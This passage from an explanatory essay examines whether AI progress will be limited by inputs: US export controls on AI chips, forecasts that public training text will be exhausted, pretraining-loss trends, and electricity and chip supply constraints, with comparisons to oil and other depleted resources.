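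Stored oil filled part of the gap. World stocks fell by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day, or roughly 350 million barrels by the end of May, and the emergency stocks of the richer countries reached their lowest level since 1990. Consumers and refiners also took 5 million barrels a day less in the second quarter. By mid-June, when the United States and Iran reached an interim agreement to reopen the strait, the price had fallen to about $82, although ships still had to clear mines from the route.

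The International Energy Agency then expected world supply to fall by 3.9 million barrels a day in 2026 and rise by 8 million in 2027, a recovery that depleted oil fields don't make. Stockpiles are a good defence against a blocked route because people can use them at once and refill them afterwards, but they could only postpone a shortage caused by depletion.

### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to train AI models. Chinese developers legally avoided the restrictions by renting American chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop this.

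The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of the H100 chips Nvidia introduced in 2022. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear buyers there will pass them on.

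Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November and may now have to wait until 2027. Chip controls are only part of the reason for the delay, because American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

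The price gap that encouraged rare earth smuggling exists for chips too. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. In late 2025, American prosecutors said one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

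China is also building a substitute. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. Western governments also prevent its manufacturers from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. But the controls guarantee Huawei customers, a guarantee Molycorp never had. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

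Developers have meanwhile learned to do more with the chips they have, much as magnet makers did with dysprosium. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first export rules. The final training run would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. On 23 November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

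But rivals can adopt the same improvements, as they could with Jevons's steam engines. When Chinese developers publish their methods, American companies can use them on many more chips. Efficiency can make up for part of an absolute shortage of computing, but it closes the gap with a rival only if the rival is slower to adopt the improvements.

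## Forecasts that AI would run out of training data

AI developers everywhere collect much of their text from the same public web. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues forecast that in 2024 the largest AI training set would be as big as the whole supply of good text. They revised the paper in 2024 and moved the date to 2028. Epoch AI, the research group where they worked, explained the change in a summary.

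### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes. Nobody had counted it, so they estimated the parts they could. About 170 million scientific papers of 6,000 words each come to roughly 1 trillion words. Digitised books added 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, and public computer code 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. These three sources made up 30 to 50 percent of the best training sets of the time, and most of the rest was selected web pages. Villalobos and colleagues used that share to scale up their combined estimate for the three sources, which gave a total of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

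The largest training set then held 2 trillion words, and the record size was doubling every 16 months, while the stock grew by only 4 or 5 percent a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using all the high-quality text by about the middle of 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050. This second forecast was much less certain, because estimates of the lower-quality stock ranged from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. Reaching anything near the upper figure would require a worldwide effort to record people's calls and messages.

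Training sets passed 9 trillion words, the forecast's estimate of the stock of useful text, at about the predicted time. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. The model was much better than its predecessor, and Meta had not run out of useful text, so the estimate was far too low.

### Why the date moved to 2028

Two findings from 2023 raised the estimated supply of training text. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform models trained on collections of books and papers. There are far more web pages than books, so this raised the estimate about fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues then found that developers can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Both increases resemble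 reserve growth in an old oil field, because neither involved newly written text.

For the revision, Villalobos and colleagues started from the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. They estimated that it holds 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted for low-quality text and repeated use, which reduced the figure to the effective stock of 400 trillion. If repetition multiplies the stock by two to five, this implies that 16 to 39 percent of the web's text is good enough to use. Epoch AI's summary gives an effective stock of 300 trillion, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

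| | 2022 version | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of good text | 9 trillion words (about 11 trillion tokens) | 400 trillion tokens, allowing for repeated use |
| Main sources | Books, papers, code and selected web pages | Filtered web pages |
| Largest training set | 2 trillion words (about 2.5 trillion tokens) | About 10 trillion tokens |
| Growth of the largest training set | Doubling every 16 months | 2.4 times a year |
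| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023–2027 | 2026–2032 |

A short calculation comes close to the median date. The number of years until the largest training set equals the stock is

T = ln(S/D) / ln(G)

where S is the effective stock, D is the largest training set today, and G is the factor by which training sets grow each year. With a stock of 400 trillion tokens and a training set of 10 trillion, S/D is 40, and its logarithm is 3.69. Dividing by the logarithm of 2.4, which is 0.875, gives 4.2 years, or 2028.

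As in the older forecasts, the growth rate matters more than the size of the stock. If training sets grew by 140 percent a year, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last 2.6 years and a stock of 1,000 trillion would last 5.3 years, so a tenfold difference in the stock changes the exhaustion date by less than three years. If they grew by 50 percent a year, the 400 trillion tokens would last nine years.

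Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the date from training compute. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter and 6 operations per parameter per token, training on D tokens takes 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3D², operations. For 400 trillion tokens, that is about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Epoch AI expected developers to reach in 2028.

Developers often train on more tokens per parameter than this recipe recommends, because a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run. Meta used about ten times the recommended ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. With compute fixed, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of the ratio, so training at a hundred times the recommended ratio requires ten times as much text. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use the whole stock by 2027 if they trained at five times the recommended ratio, and by 2025 if they trained at a hundred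 times.

### What the forecast did not claim

The forecast was that developers would use all public human text, not that progress would end. Epoch AI estimated that developers with no more text could still add parameters, with gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the benefit levelled off.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding both to the web data would delay full use by only about a year and a half, even if no law or company prevented it. They expected synthetic data and transfer learning, in which training on other kinds of data improves a model's language ability, to help more. Better training methods were also cutting the compute needed for a given result by about 60 percent a year, partly because models learned more from each token.

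Epoch AI was optimistic for much the same reason as Julian Simon. Leading developers were spending far more on chips than on data, and Epoch AI expected them to shift money towards data as text became scarce. Even so, Villalobos and colleagues doubted that training on public human text could remain the main method for another decade.

Newspapers mostly reported the forecast dates. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, encouraged the comparison with mining when he told reporters that the search for text was a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource. According to Fortune (2024), he thought AI developers might struggle to keep up their pace once they had used up the text.

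### "Peak data"

Six months later, at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, Ilya Sutskever said that training data had already peaked. He was discussing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of chips, while data does not, because "we have but one internet". CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* records his conclusion that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end".

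Sutskever was less pessimistic than the slogan suggests. Low (2024) reports that he thought existing data could still take AI further, and Maginative reports that he expected future systems to reason and act on their own. But he didn't estimate how much data exists or how much is being used, so his claim is much harder to test than Epoch AI's.

The term "peak" also fits data poorly. Oil production falls after a peak, but people keep adding text to the web, and in 2022 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the total stock was growing by about 7 percent a year. Sutskever's point holds only in the weaker sense that the stock of text grows far more slowly than training sets were growing.

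### Websites that refuse crawlers

The usable stock can also shrink if website owners refuse access. Most sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) that the owner does not want. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024). It focused on domains that supply common training collections such as C4, a large public set of web text.

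Between 2023 and 2024, website owners completely closed off at least 5 percent of the tokens in C4, including at least 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. 404 Media reports that the share of sampled sites barring all AI crawlers rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent a year later.

These restrictions barely affect a forecast based on quantity. By the formula above, if developers lost 28 percent of the whole effective stock, they would reach full use less than five months sooner. The loss in quality may matter more, because the owners of the best and most current sources were the quickest to restrict access. Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary, and a new restriction does not remove copies companies already hold, so it mainly affects new text.

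When owners refuse to let developers use their text, the effect is more like an export quota than depletion, because the text still exists and the owners may sell access to it. By June 2024, OpenAI and Google were paying some owners for good data, according to Fortune. Developers were starting to pay for text they used to take for free. The largest companies can afford this, but Longpre's group warned that the restrictions would also shut out academic researchers.

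### What developers used instead

Training sets kept growing at about the forecast rate for at least another year. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times the figure for Llama 3 a year earlier. Some of that was synthetic text, so the total overstates how much human writing Alibaba used. If growth continued at that rate, the largest training sets would hold about 150 trillion tokens by the end of 2026.

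OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their training sets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) mention in passing hundreds of trillions of tokens, and say that leading models use up to a hundred times as much data as the usual recipe calls for. If so, the largest training sets may already be about as big as the stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. The stock would then be fully used near the early end of their range of forecast dates, without progress having halted.

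Developers used four main methods to get more from the text they had. They filtered web pages with small models that predict which pages will improve training. They repeated good text, though with diminishing returns. They also had models write new text or reword old text. In 2025 Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, found that a model trained once on each of ten rewordings of the same encyclopaedia text answered 29 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 24 percent for a model trained ten times on the original. Developers also relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. This requires many problems but little new human writing.

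Patel and Han tried to measure the contribution of better training data. They trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten benchmarks. The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web and used much better filters.

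Patel and Han's models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a leading model, so the result may not hold at larger scales. Small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they can absorb so little. A large model can use mediocre text too, and a developer who filters too strictly has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger collection of lower quality. Patel and Han also warned that if data has been the main source of progress, pretraining could stall unless synthetic text can extend the supply. They did not test this, and said they had no particular reason to expect a stall.

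In November 2026, the expert panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) took the more pessimistic view that new high-quality data are running short.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

The same month, OpenAI published figures that make it hard to argue that pretraining has reached its limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Over a text of N tokens,

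loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese article on Pachocki's post, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki associated a loss of about 0.76 with a steady flow of original results on open mathematical problems. At these losses, the typical probability (geometric mean) a model gives the right token is 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

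METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, analysed the 13 published models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

The first line does not show a long pause in improvement. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, more than the line implies for the whole period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was then little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Someone who saw only these figures at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that Sutskever was right about pretraining.

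AI kept improving during the pause, mostly through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. This confirmed Sutskever's expectation that reasoning would become more important. But pretraining then started to improve again, faster than before.

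The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, applied two years of research to a large supply of unused computing power. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep fall in loss is partly OpenAI catching up and may not last. But the earlier pause would then also have come from engineering problems at OpenAI, and would not be evidence that text had run out. Kaplan (2026) shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

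The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Pachocki himself acknowledged that nobody knows how low the loss can go, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Past figures are therefore a poor guide to how close the limit is, as with Hubbert's production curves.

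Loss can also fall while new text is in short supply. Villalobos and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving for a while on a fixed stock of text. OpenAI has not published how much of the fall in loss came from data, compute or better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help to separate these three causes.

OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code. A developer can lower that loss by adding more code to the training set, even if the model gets no better at predicting other writing. Code is also one of the areas where synthetic data works best, because a computer can run a generated program and reject it if it fails. So OpenAI's models could keep getting better at predicting code even if good new prose is running short, as the AI100 panel believes.

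## Forecasts that chips or electricity would stop AI growth

The world might run out of unused training text, but chips and electricity are produced continuously, so forecasters ask how many chip factories, power plants and grid connections companies can add each year. By 2024, developers had been increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. If supply grows more slowly than that, they will eventually have to slow down to match it, but they won't have to stop.

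Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, is the most detailed attempt to locate this limit. It estimates the largest training run that electricity, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in moving information between chips) would each allow by 2030.

### The largest training run of 2030

Epoch AI based its electricity forecast on a model that Meta had just trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, so all of them together needed up to 27 megawatts. If compute kept quadrupling every year, the largest training run of 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 5,000 times as many as Meta's. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per unit of electricity, simpler arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power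 needed by a factor of 24, so power would have to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

American data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. At 15 percent growth a year, capacity would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of that 30 and could put 80 percent of its share into one training run spread over several sites. That gives 8 gigawatts, slightly more than the 6 required.

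AI gets the remainder in this calculation, so the answer is very sensitive to the growth rate. If total capacity grew by 20 percent a year instead of 15, the remainder would double to about 60 gigawatts.

Chip supply was limited by advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly. Production of the processors themselves was not the limit, since the H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. Manufacturers were planning to expand both packaging and memory production, and Epoch AI assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

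Epoch AI included text, images and video in its data estimate but left out synthetic data. It counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, a very rough guess based on evidence that ranged from 2 to 290.

Latency matters because a developer adjusts a model after each batch of training data, so chips can share the work within a batch but the batches must run one after another. If a developer linked data centres across the United States with an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, signals would need about 0.11 seconds per adjustment, which would still allow 240 million adjustments in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the model could train on at least 20 times as much text as Epoch AI thought the indexed web held. The distance between sites was therefore far from limiting training, though delays inside a data centre were somewhat closer to doing so.

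| Limit | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100s or their equivalent | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI thought electricity would likely become the limit first, followed by chips. It still concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible, and that growth could continue on trend to the end of the decade. Owen (2025) also judged the obstacles surmountable in a later Epoch AI study, *What will AI look like in 2030?*

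The range for electricity covers a factor of 100, but with fast growth this changes the date by only a few years. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If that figure quadrupled every year, it would reach the bottom of the range in late 2028 and the top in early 2032.

### The assumptions two years later

Chip supply has grown at about the rate in Epoch AI's more optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. If performance per chip improved by 44 percent, as the 2024 study assumed, the number of chips installed rose by almost 90 percent.

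The assumption about electricity now looks too cautious. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Their combined 10 to 12 gigawatts would be more than a third of the capacity the 2024 study assumed for all American AI data centres in 2030, although some of it may be abroad.

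Epoch AI was too optimistic about equipment. In 2024 it reported that transformers took up to two years to arrive and that companies could build a gas power plant in less than two years. By 2026 Horton reported waits of five years or more for large transformers and large gas turbines. AI companies' own orders are part of the reason.

### Supply and prices in 2026

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. In April 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030, which is about 25 percent a year. Because of bottlenecks, it doubted that demand would grow faster in the next few years, but it thought that investment in relieving them could push demand higher after 2030.

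Money has been plentiful, with capital spending by five large technology companies exceeding $400 billion in 2025. The IEA expected a 75 percent increase in 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported spending of $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to Epoch AI's forecast of $155.1 billion. On that trend, spending would reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027.

Rising prices were also a sign of a computing shortage. AI chips have typically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which should make an hour of computing cheaper. But according to Epoch AI, the hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May.

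Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI asked whether a "compute crunch" was coming. They estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could process for users was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Those rates can't both continue for long, because people can't use more tokens than the chips produce. Either prices rise until some users give up, or developers find ways to serve more users with the same chips. Developers have managed this to some extent. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is faster than the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity but less than half the estimated growth in demand.

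Transformers and gas turbines have the longest queues, and turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed over the winter of 2025–26, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. The IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf 2026) lists all three on a timeline of bottlenecks that runs to six years, along with advanced packaging, grid connections and new transmission lines.

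### How companies have responded

Developers can afford very expensive electricity. In 2024 an H100 chip cost about $30,000. Epoch AI calculated that building and running a gas plant to power it, even with carbon capture, would add about $6,000, or 20 percent. Developers can therefore outbid most other users of electricity, but paying more does little to speed up power line construction.

Many American developers have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of planned on-site gas projects, though the IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. The load inside an AI data centre can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, and generators also break down, so a site without a grid connection has to install generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand. That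 requires more turbines from the same backlog. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030. Small nuclear reactors will take longer. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that conditional agreements to buy their output, which don't commit anyone to finishing a reactor, grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in little more than a year.

Flexible demand could help sooner. Utilities size their networks for the few hours of highest demand, and much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to draw less power from the grid in those hours, by running on batteries or postponing some work, can connect before the utility has built enough capacity to meet everyone's peak demand. Batteries can be delivered much faster than turbines, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. Utilities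 and regulators first have to offer such contracts, and operators have to accept that some expensive chips will occasionally run slower.

Chip companies can expand some steps in production quickly. TSMC planned to more than double its monthly packaging capacity during 2024, from about 15,000 wafers (the discs on which it makes chips) to about 34,000. Memory manufacturers converted production lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, which was faster than building factories but left less ordinary memory for everyone else. After converting the spare lines, they need new factories, expensive machines and trained staff to expand further. A two-year memory shortage suggests how long that takes.

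Each new generation of chips is more efficient, and this gain requires no new power lines. Epoch AI found that the work a chip does per unit of electricity had been doubling about every three years, but the work it does per dollar had been doubling every two. A developer who spends the same amount each year therefore buys chips that need more electricity in total. At those rates, the cost of power would be about 40 percent of the cost of the chips by 2030, instead of 20 percent. Software improves much faster than hardware. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but AI agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

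### Opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

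These votes probably overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. A company that loses one site can look for another, but it can't easily build somewhere few people live. According to Kauf, companies were building 21 large AI data centres in the United States in mid-2026, and 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city of 100,000 people or more. Each move also requires a new application for a grid connection, which can take years.

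Companies could remove some objections by paying to address them. According to the IEA, a large, steady customer can lower electricity prices where power plants have spare capacity, because it spreads their fixed costs over more sales. Where supply is tight, the utility has to build more, and regulators decide whether the data centre or other customers pay. Residents who object to noise, turbines or AI itself have less reason to accept an offer of cheaper electricity.

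### A growing share of the world's chips

The best reason to expect a slowdown, regardless of delays in getting any particular input, is that the leading AI companies cannot indefinitely increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI did this by taking a larger share of the total, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster. At the end of 2025 the two companies together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services.

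The time until a group of developers would be using everything is

T = ln(1/s) / ln(G/W)

where s is their present share, G is the factor by which their computing power grows each year, and W is the factor for the world. With a share of 20 percent, and growth of four and three, T is 5.6 years. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did most recently, T falls to 3.7 years. The date is closer still if Google, Meta and xAI expand at the same pace, because those three, OpenAI and Anthropic already had perhaps a little under half of the total between them.

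This has the form of an exhaustion forecast, in which the developers are using up other people's share of the chips. Once that share is gone, the developers' computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. At recent rates, their growth would slow from fourfold to about threefold, but it would not stop.

It is less certain that the world's total can keep tripling. AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the total, investment would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, even exact doubling would take it to $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. By October 2026, construction had already pushed Alphabet and Meta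 into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

Longer training runs are a second source of growth that is also temporary. Developers have made their runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If they then stop getting longer, training compute will grow 2.9-fold a year instead of fourfold, unless developers add chips faster. British coal output had a similar temporary boost in the 1850s and 1860s, when steam power was still spreading through railways, ships and factories.

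### Progress with less compute

These forecasts assume that better AI requires ever larger training runs. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent gains in model capabilities had come mostly from better algorithms rather than more compute. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available. Outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

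If training had followed the trend that Epoch AI extended to 2030, the largest runs of 2026 would have used about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, but most of that year's Claude models used less than an eighth of that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data to show that the earlier Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss. Their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, mainly because of better reinforcement learning.

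In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement, because it says "most", is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The statement also does not cover OpenAI or Google. It is still strong evidence that a developer can stay at the front for a year without following the old trend in most of its models.

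Chips can be scarce even when training runs are fairly small, because companies also use them to serve customers and run experiments. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of their top speed, a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so most of the company's computing must go to other uses. Epoch AI's 2024 study compared the supply of chips and power with the needs of a single enormous training run, but the shortage of 2026 came largely from people using the models.

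Experiments are the reason that algorithmic progress does not free developers from the supply of chips. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. The exponents are assumptions. With these values, doubling the compute alone speeds up progress by 37 percent. If compute stopped growing, a company would need about 3.5 times the labour to double its pace, and much of that labour would come from AI models, which need chips too.

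## Where the comparison between mined resources and AI inputs fails

Ferguson and Levin make the best case for comparing data with oil. Some oil flows out of shallow wells, and some is locked in rock and worth extracting only when the price is high. Similarly, a few datasets are clean, labelled and free to download, but far more information is in badly scanned handwriting, unlabelled video or private databases. Before ChatGPT, AI brought in so little revenue that companies had reason to collect only the cheapest data. Ferguson and Levin agree that the cheap data are nearly used up, but they expect models that can do legal or medical work to bring in enough revenue to pay for more expensive sources.

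They cite estimates that search engines cannot reach 96 to 99.8 percent of online data, and that about 90 percent of high-value collections such as the British National Archives have not been digitised. They think the largest source may be information that nobody yet records, such as the hand movements of surgeons. They call these sources "proven reserves", but in mining terms most are only resources, because nobody has shown that developers could collect them legally and at a profit.

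Text even has something like a backstop, since people can write more of it. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year. Wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which they thought uneconomical for general training. Even if all of the text were good and developers trained on it as many times as they do on web pages, a year's typing would delay full use of the stock by only five to ten months.

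### Text survives its use

Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) contrast a kilogram of rice, which people can eat only once, with a million labelled images, which any number of companies can use at the same time. They write that if factory equipment were nonrival, every car worker could use the whole industry's machines at once.

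After a model had been trained on all the public text, that text would still be available for the next model and to every competitor. Training sets would no longer grow quickly, but they would not have to shrink as oil output does after its peak.

Hotelling's rule does not apply either, because a newspaper can license the same archive year after year, while an oil company can sell a barrel only once. The price of the licence depends on how well the newspaper can stop companies from using the archive without paying, so it is a poor guide to how much text will be available later.

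Nonrival data can still be hard to get. Jones and Tonetti describe hospitals that each use their own patients' images to train software to detect skin cancer. Software trained on all the hospitals' images would be better, but a hospital may gain too little from selling its images, or the law may forbid the sale. Companies may also hoard data because they fear helping a competitor. Much of what Ferguson and Levin count as reserves is private data of this kind.

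The benefit of reusing the same text does decline. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that repetition can make a text collection worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. They assumed no more than five times, because the higher figures would require a very inefficient number of passes. If each pass through the text adds 80 percent as much as the one before, four passes are worth about three times as much as one. Under that assumption, no number of passes is worth more than five times as much as one, so a developer who wants more needs another source.

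### Chips and electricity have no stock to exhaust

Making a chip this year does not reduce the number that can be made next year, and each chip works for several years. Suppose chips last five years and the computing power that factories add each year has been growing 2.7-fold annually. If factory output then levelled off, the total computing power in use would still roughly triple over the next four years, because new chips would arrive much faster than old ones wore out. Oil can be burned only once, so when its output stops growing, its use does too.

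The time and permission needed to build plants and power lines limit the supply of electricity, and a finished line can carry as much power in its twentieth year as in its first. Fuel for the plants can run short, but none of the main forecasts about electricity for AI depends on that.

### How little time a larger stock buys

Rapid growth makes the comparison with oil much less reassuring. When training sets grow by a factor G each year, multiplying the stock of text by k delays full use by

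extra years = ln(k) / ln(G)

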